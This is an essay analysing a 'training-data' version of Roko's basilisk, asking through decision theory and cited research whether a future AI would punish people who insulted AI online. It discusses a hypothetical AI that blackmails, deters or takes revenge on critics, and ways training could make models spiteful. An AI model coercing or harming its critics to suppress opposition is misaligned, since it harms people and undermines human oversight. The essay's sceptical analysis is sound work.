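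It is also unclear which AI would mind. Yitz's tweets were about Bing. A later system might have no interest in defending Bing, and if it came from a competitor, bad publicity for Bing might even have helped it. The premise requires an AI that benefits when people keep quiet about AI in general, or at least about the particular systems they insulted.

Some people may have a simpler fear, that an AI will hate being insulted and enjoy getting even. This fear doesn't depend on premises 3 to 6, because such an AI would punish critics whether or not anyone had foreseen it. In Schelling's terms, the prospect of punishment would then be a warning rather than a threat. Supporting this fear would require evidence that developers are likely to build an AI that desires revenge. Sydney's outbursts are some evidence that a model can imitate that desire.

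### How it differs from Roko's argument

The two arguments share their acausal premise. Most of the rest is different:

| | Roko's basilisk | The training-data version |
|---|---|---|
| What is demanded | Money for work on existential risk, as much as the donor can spare | Silence about AI's faults, or praise |
| Who is targeted | People who foresaw the AI and gave too little | People who wrote hostile things about AI |
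| What evidence the AI has | Unspecified; it would need to know what people had understood and what they gave | The remarks themselves, in training data or in documents it can retrieve |
| What the punishment is | A "living hell", possibly for a simulation of the donor | Unspecified; fears range from worse treatment by a search engine to physical harm |
| What the AI gains | It exists sooner, or is likelier to exist at all, and so saves more lives | Less opposition, and perhaps friendlier training text |

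The demand is much cheaper in the newer version. Roko's AI wants a donor's whole disposable income, while this one wants her to close a browser tab. A threat doesn't have to be very credible to make someone give up something that small. (Silence has costs of its own if a lot of people choose it.)

The AI's motive is weaker in the training-data version, though. Roko's AI was supposed to do something horrible to save an enormous number of lives, and it is hard to find a similar justification for punishing someone who called a chatbot creepy. The training-data version works better with a selfish AI, so it lacks the idea that disturbed people who hoped to build a good one, which was that even a good AI might punish people.

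Roko's AI would single out people who had thought about its threat, since only they could have responded to it. A hostile post doesn't show whether its author had done so, even though it looks like better evidence because it is written down and often has a date and a name on it. Most people who swear at chatbots have presumably never considered that a future AI might punish rudeness. Punishing them could not be part of a policy that works by changing their behaviour, because they never made the prediction that was supposed to change it.

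## Why does the threat depend on acausal reasoning?

Punishing someone for an old post sounds like ordinary cause and effect. Suppose that Ana, an invented critic, writes something hostile about AI, and that an AI reads it years later and hurts her. With made-up dates, the events run in this order:

1. In 2026 Ana posts a hostile remark about AI under her own name.
2. In 2027 a developer's software copies the post into a collection of training data.
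3. In 2039 the developer trains an AI on that collection.
4. In 2040 the AI, which by now can do what it likes to Ana, decides whether to punish her for the post.

Each event helps to cause the next, so Ana doesn't need an unusual decision theory to worry about 2040. Suppose the post has a value of 10 to her and punishment has a value of −1,000. If she were certain that the AI would punish her for posting and leave her alone otherwise, she would end up with −990 if she posted and 0 if she stayed silent. Under CDT, she should stay silent, just as a driver shouldn't park where she is certain to be fined more than the space is worth. EDT and FDT lead to the same choice.

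By 2040, the AI can't prevent Ana's post by punishing her, so she should expect punishment only if the AI has some other reason to carry it out.

### What the AI gets out of it

Suppose punishing Ana would cost the AI 1, in whatever it cares about, and her silence in 2026 would have been worth 20 to it. There are three possible outcomes:

| | Ana's payoff | The AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps quiet | 0 | 20 |
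| Ana posts and the AI spares her | 10 | 0 |
| Ana posts and the AI punishes her | −990 | −1 |

The AI would prefer that Ana had kept quiet. Once she has posted, its only options are to spare her, for a payoff of 0, or punish her, for a payoff of −1. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore spares her. If Ana can work this out in 2026, she posts and gets her payoff of 10. The blackmailer likewise drops the matter of the photograph once his victim has refused to pay.

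Even if the AI came out of training with a perfect index of every hostile remark and its author, punishing Ana would still lower its payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. The index would even give it a slight reason not to punish her, since a hostile post under her name proves that fear of future AIs did not stop her.

An AI that follows EDT would also spare Ana, although it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so the agent's choice can be evidence about its contents. But the AI has already read Ana's post and knows that she didn't keep quiet, so punishing her can't be evidence that she did.

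The argument needs a kind of acausal reasoning in which the AI does not decide whether to punish based only on what punishment would achieve once the post exists. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the relevant idea, policy selection. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. An agent that uses policy selection follows the rule that would have been best overall, even when another action would be better given what it has observed.

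For Ana's AI, the two rules are "punish people who post" and "spare them". If Ana can foresee which rule the AI will follow, she stays quiet under the first rule, and the AI gets 20 without losing the 1 for punishing her. Under the second rule, she posts and the AI gets 0. An FDT agent compares the rules this way because it treats Ana's prediction as depending on its own decision procedure. It therefore seems to have a reason to punish, provided Ana can foresee the rule and would give in to it.

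### Precommitting too late

CDT sometimes recommends precommitment, but that would not lead an AI that started out with CDT to bind itself to punish people like Ana. The AI would have to make the commitment before Ana decides whether to post, and in 2026 it does not exist.

Soares and Fallenstein worked through a similar problem of timing, in which an AI that trades on the stock market faces a researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a computer virus that will cost both him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since that loses less money. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus.

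An AI that follows CDT will rewrite itself to refuse to pay if it can do so before the researcher gets its code. The researcher then reads the new code and doesn't release the virus. But suppose the AI can rewrite itself only after he has a copy of the original code. Becoming an AI that refuses would still be its best option, because he can predict from the original code whether it will do so. A CDT agent won't make the change, because it treats his prediction as independent of what it does now. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing to pay would just cost it another $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

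They conclude that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will learn to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite, but will keep doing badly in those that began before it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* makes the same point about a successor that a CDT agent designs. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined only the parent and inferred what kind of successor it would write.

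In these examples of blackmail the AI is the victim, whereas Ana's AI would be making the threat, but the dates matter in the same way. A CDT agent in 2040 treats whatever Ana imagined in 2026 as fixed. If it bound itself to punish people who posted in 2026, it would commit itself to losing 1 per person without changing anything they did. It might still have a reason to bind itself to punish people who post from 2040 onwards, since they can find out about the commitment before posting.

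Developers don't have to build an AI that starts out with CDT, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that they shouldn't, partly because such an AI is so easy to blackmail. Developers might deliberately build an AI that reasons acausally about the past, or training might produce one by accident. But an AI would not necessarily come to reason this way just by becoming more intelligent and improving itself, because a CDT agent has no reason, by its own standards, to start caring about predictions that people made before it existed.

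A developer in 2026 could make the commitment instead, by announcing that it was building an AI to punish hostile writers and then building it. Ana would have a causal reason to take this seriously if she believed the developer. But it would be an ordinary threat made by people, and she would have heard about it before she posted. The fear about training data is supposed to arise without any such announcement.

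### Making an example of Ana

An AI that reasons only about causes could still punish Ana to frighten somebody else. Suppose Ben is thinking of posting a hostile remark in 2041. His silence would raise the AI's utility by 20, and punishing Ana in public would lower it by 1. The punishment is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Ben keeps quiet by more than five percentage points. Courts punish past crimes partly to deter other people in the same way.

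Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, write that there are fairly clear theoretical reasons to punish someone who has harmed you if you expect to deal with them again. This could apply to Ana if she is still posting in 2040. Some current models behave consistently with this logic in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that certain Google models refused to cooperate again after a single defection. The same models cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10, when their opponents could no longer retaliate. Threatening permanent retaliation can benefit a player in such a game because it can influence the opponent's remaining moves, but later punishment cannot change what Ana posted in 2026.

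Deterrence gives a CDT agent a reason to punish, but only in an odd situation. The AI must be able to hurt anyone it likes, yet still be vulnerable to what Ben writes about it. If it could delete his post, it would have no need to frighten him. Ben must also hear about Ana's punishment and understand that it was for a post from 2026.

Even then, Ana is a poor person to make an example of. Punishing someone who posted in 2040, after the AI had warned everybody, would teach Ben a much clearer lesson. Punishing very old posts might even weaken the deterrent. If Ben wrote something hostile in 2030 and the AI punishes people for remarks of that age, he already faces punishment, and keeping quiet in 2041 may not help him. The deterrent depends on how much obedience lowers the chance of punishment, which is why a blackmailer who publishes the photograph either way gives his victim no reason to obey.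 An AI that wanted silence from 2040 onwards might do better to announce an amnesty for everything written before then.

If the AI does punish Ana, its threat is aimed at Ben. It gains nothing from any fear she felt in 2026 and, unlike Roko's AI, would have the same reason to punish her if she had never thought it might.

### Revenge for its own sake

An AI might also simply want to hurt people who insulted AI. If it gained 5 from revenge on Ana and lost 1 by carrying out the punishment, it would end up 4 better off, so CDT would recommend punishing her. Macé and colleagues define "spite" as a desire to frustrate what others want, held for its own sake. One form is vengefulness, in which an agent values harm to those it thinks have wronged it. They distinguish this from punishing people for a further purpose, such as deterrence.

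They suggest four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Spite can work as a commitment device. If other agents in training believe that an agent will take revenge whatever it costs, they may give in to its demands, so training favours the vengeful agent.
- It can follow directly from competition. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can win by lowering everyone else's score.
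- A model can pick it up from people. If it learns to imitate humans who retaliate even when this does them no good, it may learn to want retaliation.
- It can be a mistake in generalisation, in which a tendency that was useful or harmless in training becomes something worse elsewhere.

Human revenge may be an example of the last of these. Macé and colleagues think revenge probably developed because it deterred people, but they cite a review suggesting that people do not consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. They also explain how training could fail to correct excessive punishment. If every agent in a training environment cooperates because defecting would bring permanent retaliation, the retaliation never happens, so training never penalises it for being too harsh.

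The commitment device comes closest to what Roko had in mind. A vengeful AI carries out threats that a calculating CDT agent would drop, and it may get its way as a result. But vengefulness would have benefited the AI by frightening the agents it met during training in 2039, and Ana's fear in 2026 would have played no part in that.

Imitation is more interesting for the training-data version because text could supply a motive as well as a list of names. A model trained on many stories and arguments in which insulted people get even might learn to seek revenge. Ana's post would contribute almost nothing to this, since it would depend on how people in general write about revenge. A model could learn vengefulness from text that never mentions AI, and then find Ana's post through a search.

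Ana would be in danger only if the desire also extended to people who insulted earlier systems and lasted until the AI was powerful enough to act on it. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable than an agent's other features, since agents tend to protect what they want, but they say it is very unclear how an AI's eventual goals would relate to the way developers trained it. Whether current models show any hostility towards their critics is a separate question that researchers can test.

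Most people who worry about their old tweets probably imagine a vengeful AI. It would punish Ana because of what she wrote, and she would have been safer keeping quiet. But the prospect of revenge would be a warning rather than a threat in Schelling's sense, and it would not depend on acausal reasoning.

### What if Ana is already in the simulation?

Roko's idea that an AI might punish simulations of dead donors has a more alarming version, in which it may already be 2040 or later and the Ana deciding whether to post may be the simulated one. She would then have a selfish reason to keep quiet, because the punishment would happen to her.

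Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* examines this kind of threat. Dr. Evil is on an impregnable moon base, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, it will be tortured. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

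Dr. Evil and his duplicate both remember being Dr. Evil. Elga uses a further case to argue that a person who knows he has been duplicated should treat the two possibilities about who he is as equally likely. Researchers put a man called Al to sleep, duplicate him, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al. If it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al, and if he trusted that memory completely, he would be certain that the coin had landed heads. This seems wrong, because he expected someone to wake up with these memories however the coin landed. He has learnt nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance.

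If Ana knew that the AI would run one perfect simulation of this moment and punish the simulated Ana for posting, then by Elga's principle she should assign a 50% probability to being the simulated Ana. The expected value of posting would then be 10 − (50% × 1,000) = −490, so according to CDT, she should keep quiet.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone drawing a card from a full deck faces a risk, because he can calculate the odds, but someone who has no idea how to assign the odds is merely uncertain and should not pretend that they are fifty-fifty. Elga was also uneasy about his own conclusion, because it would let Dr. Evil protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that had his experiences and would be tortured if they *did* surrender. The defence force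 could respond by making thousands, and Dr. Evil could then make millions.

Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only to someone who already believes that the duplicates exist. He explicitly rejects the idea that a person should take every possible world containing a deceived copy of her as seriously as the world she seems to be in. Ana has no message like the one Dr. Evil received from people who never lie, so she still needs some reason to think that an AI is simulating her.

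The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* gives an argument that thinking about the threat is evidence of being in a simulation. It compares an ordinary world, in which perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about this sort of threat, with a world that an AI has filled with simulated people thinking about it. If Ana reasons as though she were picked at random from everyone in her world, she is about 10,000 times as likely to be thinking about the threat in the simulated world. This would be strong evidence for that world, but she still has to combine it with how likely the world was to begin with. If she started by giving it one chance in a billion, she would end up at about one in 100,000. The writer later doubted the argument because each world contains exactly one person who is Ana, so the fact that she is thinking about the threat might not favour either world.

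The bigger problem, whatever the odds, is that punishing a simulation of Ana can't make the real Ana keep quiet in 2026, which is what the AI wanted. By the time the AI can simulate her, she has either kept quiet or not. The Philosophy Defense Force makes its duplicate while the real Dr. Evil can still surrender, and sends him a message about it, so its threat can cause him to save the Earth. Ana's AI is fourteen years too late to influence her that way. Although the simulation gives Ana a causal reason to fear punishment, the AI would still have to reason acausally, or want revenge for its own sake, to have a reason to punish her.

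A commenter on the post made much the same objection, that no rational agent carries out a threat unless doing so causes it some benefit. The writer replied that the AI might worry that it was in a simulation too, and that its own simulator would punish it for failing to punish Ana. That would be a causal motive, but the simulator would need a reason to care. If its reason was fear of a simulator of its own, that second simulator would need a reason too. Another commenter imagined a chain of such fears lasting until the heat death of the universe, with nobody at the end to do the punishing.

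### When the AI might be the simulation

A CDT agent could also have a reason to punish Ana if she simulates its thoughts in 2026 to try to predict what it will do. The simulated AI would be deciding whether to punish her, just like the real one. An AI that can't tell which of the two it is has to allow for the possibility that it is the simulation, in which case deciding to punish would *cause* Ana to keep quiet.

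With the numbers from Ana's case, let *c* be the chance that the AI is the simulated one. If it is, deciding to punish Ana gains the real AI 20. If it isn't, punishing her costs 1. A CDT agent that cares about what happens to the real AI should punish if

20*c* > 1 − *c*,

which means if *c* is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Philosophers have discussed this possibility in connection with Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor who works by simulating the participant's thoughts. The simulated participant will presumably stop existing soon after deciding, whatever it decides, so an entirely selfish participant might as well assume that it is the real one. The paper finds this kind of selfishness hard to defend. People change from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about a near-identical mind would have no reason to care about their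 own future self.

The argument can work only if the prediction is so detailed that the AI might mistake itself for the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, we can stipulate that the predictor is that good, but Ana is a person trying to imagine the thoughts of an AI that nobody has built. Her guess might be correct, but her thinking is nothing like a running copy of the AI. If the AI can find things in its training data that Ana never knew, it has excellent evidence that it isn't something she imagined.

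## Could a person know enough about a future AI for its threat to work?

Suppose the AI of 2040 does reason acausally, so it doesn't rule out punishing Ana just because it would be too late to change anything. It might do even better by punishing nobody, as long as people like Ana had expected it to punish them.

### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Yudkowsky raised this objection to Roko's basilisk on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that any AI that might blackmail people would much prefer them to believe in the blackmail without it using any resources to punish them. An AI that punishes nobody doesn't need to find out who posted what. If Ana fears it anyway, it gains the 20 when her fear keeps her quiet and avoids losing the 1 when it doesn't.

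Yudkowsky compared such a threat to the prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates in the belief that the cooperation will be returned. To be sure of not being exploited in this way, a player has to know a great deal about how the other one decides. For a blackmailer, the equivalent of defecting is bluffing. An AI gains nothing from actually intending to carry out its threat unless its victims can tell that it isn't bluffing.

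He thought that two AIs with very good knowledge of each other, both strongly motivated to cooperate, might solve this problem. He doubted that a human could, and saw no reason to try, since the only reward would be to give a blackmailer a motive to hurt you. In a passage that a commenter quoted in *Todays xkcd*, he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get blackmailed this way on purpose. (He also mentioned other obstacles, which he kept to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw, so nobody else can weigh them.)

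A commenter called Shmi suspected that the acausal part was irrelevant, because people also have to judge whether an ordinary threatener means it. But another commenter, Vaniver, had pointed out that you can watch a real person and conclude that they will lash out without considering whether it benefits them. Vaniver didn't know how to get that impression of a hypothetical agent.

### How much does Ana have to know?

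Yudkowsky wrote that the victim would need "very strong knowledge" of the blackmailer. Based on the numbers in Ana's case, it seems that much weaker knowledge would be enough.

Let *p*₁ be the chance that Ana keeps quiet if the AI is a punisher, and *p*₀ the chance that she keeps quiet if it is not. A punisher gets 20 if she keeps quiet and loses 1 if she posts, so it can expect 20*p*₁ − 1(1 − *p*₁). An AI that spares everyone can expect 20*p*₀. The gain from being a punisher is therefore

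20(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − 1(1 − *p*₁).

| Chance of silence if the AI is a punisher (*p*₁) | Chance of silence if it is not (*p*₀) | Gain from being a punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | −1.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.265 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

The gap between the two chances matters, not how frightened Ana is. Suppose she reads an alarming article about vengeful AIs, and it raises her chance of keeping quiet from 10% to 30% whatever the real AI is like. The AI gains 4 from the article, but it would gain the same 4 if it never punished anyone, so the article gives it no reason to punish.

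If there is a gap, though, it can be small. With *p*₁ at 0.30, the AI breaks even when the gap is 0.035.

Suppose Ana guesses whether the AI is a punisher, and is equally good at recognising punishers and non-punishers. She keeps quiet 60% of the time if she guesses that it is a punisher and 10% of the time if she guesses that it isn't. The AI then does better as a punisher if she guesses right more than about 53.2% of the time, which is only slightly above the 50% she would get by chance.

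Ana's guesses do have to vary with the AI, and being right isn't enough. If she assumes that no AI will ever punish anyone, she may well be right, but she would have assumed the same about an AI that would punish people. *p*₁ and *p*₀ are then equal, so no AI could have threatened her.

Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about prediction in general. They call it a common misconception that problems like Newcomb's arise only with perfect predictors, and say it would be enough for programmers to predict their own AI with 90% accuracy. They also think it prudent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who will make the same choice as you 90% of the time. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2, and cooperating is better whenever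 the choices match more than 75% of the time. A much weaker link is enough for Ana's AI, because it stands to gain twenty times what it risks.

So Yudkowsky's objection works only if Ana's silence is almost unrelated to what the AI decides. Showing that her knowledge is imperfect isn't enough.

### Is the correlation near zero?

A very powerful AI with twenty years of Ana's posts and emails might be able to predict what she would do in many kinds of situations. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a paper on free will and prediction, argues that predicting another agent requires only slightly more computing power than that agent has.

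The threat depends on Ana's ability to predict the AI, which is hard for her because it has more computing power than she does. The AI's knowledge of her might even give it a reason to spare her. If it can tell from her writing that she had no idea how it would decide, it can conclude that its policy had no effect on whether she stayed silent.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* also mentions that a predictor should avoid telling people her predictions about them before they come true, because people could defy the predictions. People who worry about vengeful AIs often publish their predictions, and developers may train later models on that writing. The AI could therefore know Ana's forecast of its behaviour before it decides what to do. An AI committed to a fixed policy wouldn't try to prove her wrong, but Ana would also have to know that the AI had this commitment.

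One argument for a real correlation comes from RowanE, a commenter in *Todays xkcd*, who pointed out that people have "more than zero information" about future AI, since humans will build it if anyone does. Ana can study the models of 2026 and read about how developers train them. If developers are carelessly producing models that hold grudges, she might notice and watch what she posts, and an AI descended from those models might well be a punisher. If developers are careful, she posts freely and the AI of 2040 is more likely to be harmless. Across possible futures, silence and punishment would then tend to occur together, quite possibly by more than three and a half points.

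This correlation is the wrong kind for an FDT agent, because the developers' habits cause both Ana's caution and the AI's character. Sparing Ana would not make the developers of 2026 any more careful, so an FDT agent should ignore their habits, just as it ignores the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. In the formula, *p*₁ and *p*₀ have to stand for what Ana would have done if the AI's decision procedure had produced one answer or the other, not for how often quiet people and vengeful AIs turn up in the same world.

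For an FDT agent, then, the correlation has to come from Ana working through some version of the calculation that the AI will perform in 2040 as she thinks about her decision. JoshuaFox, another commenter in the thread, described acausal trade as a deal between two agents who can each model the other well enough to prove things about it. He said the argument holds in the limiting case of perfect knowledge and infinite computing power, and that in real life it depends on how well the two can model each other. In 2026, Ana has no AI to model, because nobody will train it until 2039. Even if she had the parameters of a current model, she couldn't tell from them what it would do in a situation this strange.

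### Would a rough model do?

Someone who takes the threat seriously can reply that Ana doesn't have to model the whole AI. She needs to model only the part that determines whether it punishes her, and the argument for punishing her is short enough to fit in a forum post. If Ana and the AI both work through that argument, they have performed the same calculation, however large the rest of the AI's mind is.

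Research on cooperation gives this reply some support. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), computer programs play the game after reading each other's source code. The simplest program of this kind cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a trivial difference in code can prevent two programs from cooperating. The paper uses the logic of mathematical proof to construct programs that also cooperate with programs unlike themselves, but never with one that would defect against them.

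Players may not even need access to each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that players who see only a single number measuring how similar they are can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as under complete transparency. It also reports that simple machine learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

Current language models also respond to similarity scores. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. At least six always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100%. Some switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

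In all three papers, the players get information about each other by reading code or from a score, but no one can give Ana a score. Her situation is closer to an odd variation in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which the models learned only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated anyway. The message changed their behaviour even though it contained no information about the other player, so it would have had the same effect whoever that player was. Ana's fear may work the same way, in which case it raises *p*₁ and *p*₀ together, as the alarming article does.

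The experiments also model threats less well than cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players want to end up cooperating. Chicken is closer to a threat because each player wants the other to back down, and in that game the score affected the models mostly when it was low. Cooperation based on similarity also became very difficult with more than two players, and a threat against hostile writers would involve one AI and millions of people.

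Another problem is that the AI's decision may depend on more than the short argument. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the two calculators agree because both stop after the same sum. If one performed a million further operations before displaying anything, you could infer very little about its result from the other's answer. A powerful AI could go through the whole case for punishing Ana and then consider how other people would react, whether to bluff instead, and many things Ana has never thought of. Her calculation would match only an early step of its reasoning, so she could not use it to predict the outcome.

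If the AI's reasoning is simple enough for Ana to follow, it presumably includes Yudkowsky's objection, which is also short. An AI that has considered that objection will notice that Ana can't distinguish it from a bluffer, and will spare her. So her best rough model of the AI predicts no punishment.

The reply shows that Ana wouldn't need the AI's source code. But she would need some reason to believe that the AI's decision depends on the few steps she can follow, and nobody seems to have offered one.

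### What if punishment costs almost nothing?

Perhaps the AI is so powerful that it would lose very little by punishing Ana. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.001, the break-even gap falls from 3.5 percentage points to 0.0035.

The AI could save more by punishing only some offenders. With Ana's payoffs, even a one-in-fifty chance of punishment should deter her, and it would cost the AI a fiftieth as much on average. (It would also make her task harder, since she would have to tell an AI that punishes one critic in fifty from an AI that punishes none.)

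This reply seriously weakens the objection. It is easy to believe that Ana's silence is almost unrelated to the AI's decision, but much harder to be confident that the gap is below four in a hundred thousand.

But a low cost matters only relative to the benefit, and a benefit of 20 was generous, given how little one post affects public opinion. If Ana's silence is worth only 0.01 to the AI, then even with a cost of 0.001 the break-even gap rises to seven percentage points, twice its original size. The cost may also include more than computing power, since hurting people over old posts gives everyone else a reason to oppose the AI.

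When the gap is this small, it is also hard to tell whether *p*₁ is higher or lower than *p*₀. Some people who foresee a vengeful AI will keep quiet, while others will campaign against building it, as Roko did. If the campaigners have more effect, *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, and punishment leaves the AI worse off however few resources it uses. An AI that had no idea which effect was larger might reasonably treat the gap as zero on average, and it would then spare her if punishing her used even a tiny amount of resources.

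### Committing before reading the post

In *Todays xkcd*, a commenter called Jiro tried to defend the basilisk argument with a different kind of precommitment. Jiro argued that the AI can commit itself after its victim decides, as long as it doesn't yet know the decision. While the decision is "inside a box that it has not yet opened", the AI can average over the worlds in which the victim gives in and those in which the victim refuses. It will commit to punishing if doing so is better on average.

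Another commenter, wedrifid, objected that you cannot precommit until you exist. That is true, but Jiro's AI only has to exist before it looks. A third commenter, whose username is bogus, thought that precommitment was redundant once agents reason acausally. This seems right for an AI that uses policy selection, because it already behaves as it would have committed itself to behave. The average that Jiro describes is then the formula above, whether or not the AI commits early.

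Early commitment could matter for an AI that follows EDT. Such an AI spares Ana once it has read her post, but before reading it, the AI could treat its own commitment as evidence about her. It could even use the correlation that comes from the developers' habits, which an FDT agent ignores. Jiro's idea therefore extends the threat to some AIs that would otherwise be harmless. The extension is probably small, because an AI trained on the text of the 2020s would already know much about how developers behaved then and would learn little from its own commitment.

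In the training-data version, if Ana's insult is famous, the AI has the information from the moment training ends and has no chance to commit first. If she is obscure, the AI doesn't have her post until a search retrieves it, so it can commit before then. Early commitment is therefore a better strategy against obscure critics than against famous ones.

In either case, a commitment made in 2040 adds nothing to what Ana knows in 2026. Jiro answered that a person can predict that the AI would be better off committing, and so must assume it will. But the AI is better off committing only if Ana would not have assumed the same of an AI that made no commitment. If she assumes the commitment regardless, *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and with both at 0.30 the commitment brings the AI no benefit and leaves it 0.70 worse off on average.

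Jiro compared the AI to terrorists whose ideology makes them carry out threats that don't benefit them, which works like a precommitment. People believe such threats partly because they have seen the group carry out others, but Ana has no such record for the AI. Jiro also said that a person who can't or won't follow the reasoning to its end escapes the threat, because they are in effect committed to ignoring it. Yudkowsky's account of what anyone can know about such an AI implies that nobody can follow the reasoning that far, so this exception would cover everyone.

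## Should someone who takes the threat seriously give in?

Suppose Ana can somehow tell in 2026 whether the AI of 2040 will punish hostile writers. If it will punish them whether or not the threat would have silenced them, she should keep quiet. But an AI that punishes people to silence them has a reason to punish Ana only if expecting punishment would silence her. If she would post anyway, it may have no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein worked out this argument for blackmailers who send an actual demand.

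### Mechanical blackmail

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, it sends the target a letter, and she can't stop it. She can predict the target's behavior perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

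When the letter arrives, the program is already running, so paying costs the target $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. CDT recommends paying. EDT does too, because once the letter has come, learning that the target had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer can foresee this and therefore starts the program, so agents who follow either theory lose $1,000.

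An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure answered such a letter with "pay" or with "refuse", given that the blackmailer's prediction also depends on that answer. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees losing $1,000,000 and gaining nothing, so the program is never started and the agent loses nothing. FDT therefore recommends refusing even with the letter in hand, and because the agent would refuse, the blackmailer never sends it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse.

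The argument survives some error in the prediction. Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while paying costs $1,000 every time, so FDT recommends refusing if *e* is below 0.1%. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and the FDT agent refuses. If she is unlucky, she will be holding a letter that the blackmailer sent by mistake, and she will lose $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%. They presumably meant 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

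This blackmailer is also unusually easy to deter, because she stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000. Starting the program makes sense only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid, so even a 1% chance that the target will refuse makes it too risky for her.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call the case of the AI investor and the researcher with the virus "retro blackmail." The researcher copies the AI's original code before the AI can rewrite itself. A CDT agent does not rewrite its code, because it treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now, and he collects $100 million.

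An FDT agent reasons that the researcher's model of it will produce the same answer it does. If that answer is to refuse, the researcher does not release the virus and the agent loses nothing, whereas it would lose $100 million by paying. The agent therefore refuses, even though the researcher already has a copy of its code.

The recommendation of evidential decision theory (EDT) depends on what the agent knows. Before the agent learns whether the blackmailer has released the virus, EDT recommends that it rewrite itself to refuse, because doing so would be evidence that he predicted a refusal and did not release the virus. If the agent has missed that chance and the virus is out, EDT recommends paying.

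EDT agents can also be exploited without a threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's problems, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million if asked. He asks only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. His message explains all this. Once the message arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so the EDT agent pays. On average this policy costs it $100.2 million, against $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since the payment has no effect on the scandal. Someone who deletes a post because deleting it feels like a sign that she will be safe is making a similar mistake.

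### If Ana posts whatever she predicts

The target of mechanical blackmail acts after the blackmailer, while Ana acts fourteen years before the AI. The reasoning still carries over if the AI reasons acausally, because it then picks the rule that works best given how people respond to their predictions of it. Suppose that Ana predicts its rule correctly and follows one of two policies of her own:

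| | The AI spares everyone | The AI punishes people who post |
|---|---|---|
| Ana posts whatever she predicts | Ana 10, AI 0 | Ana −990, AI −1 |
| Ana keeps quiet if she predicts punishment | Ana 10, AI 0 | Ana 0, AI 20 |

If the AI knows that Ana would post regardless, it gains nothing by being a punisher and loses 1, so it does better to spare her, and she gets 10. If it knows that she would give in, it does better to be a punisher, so it gets 20 and she gets 0. Ana should therefore be someone who posts.

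Someone who assumes that Ana's policy can't affect the AI's rule would read the same table column by column. If the AI spares everyone, her two policies are equally good, but if it punishes, keeping quiet is 990 better. On this reading, she should give in. Both readings use the same numbers and differ only on whether the AI's rule would change with Ana's policy. The AI has a reason to let its rule change if it wants silence, but not if it wants revenge, in which case refusing to be intimidated would not protect Ana.

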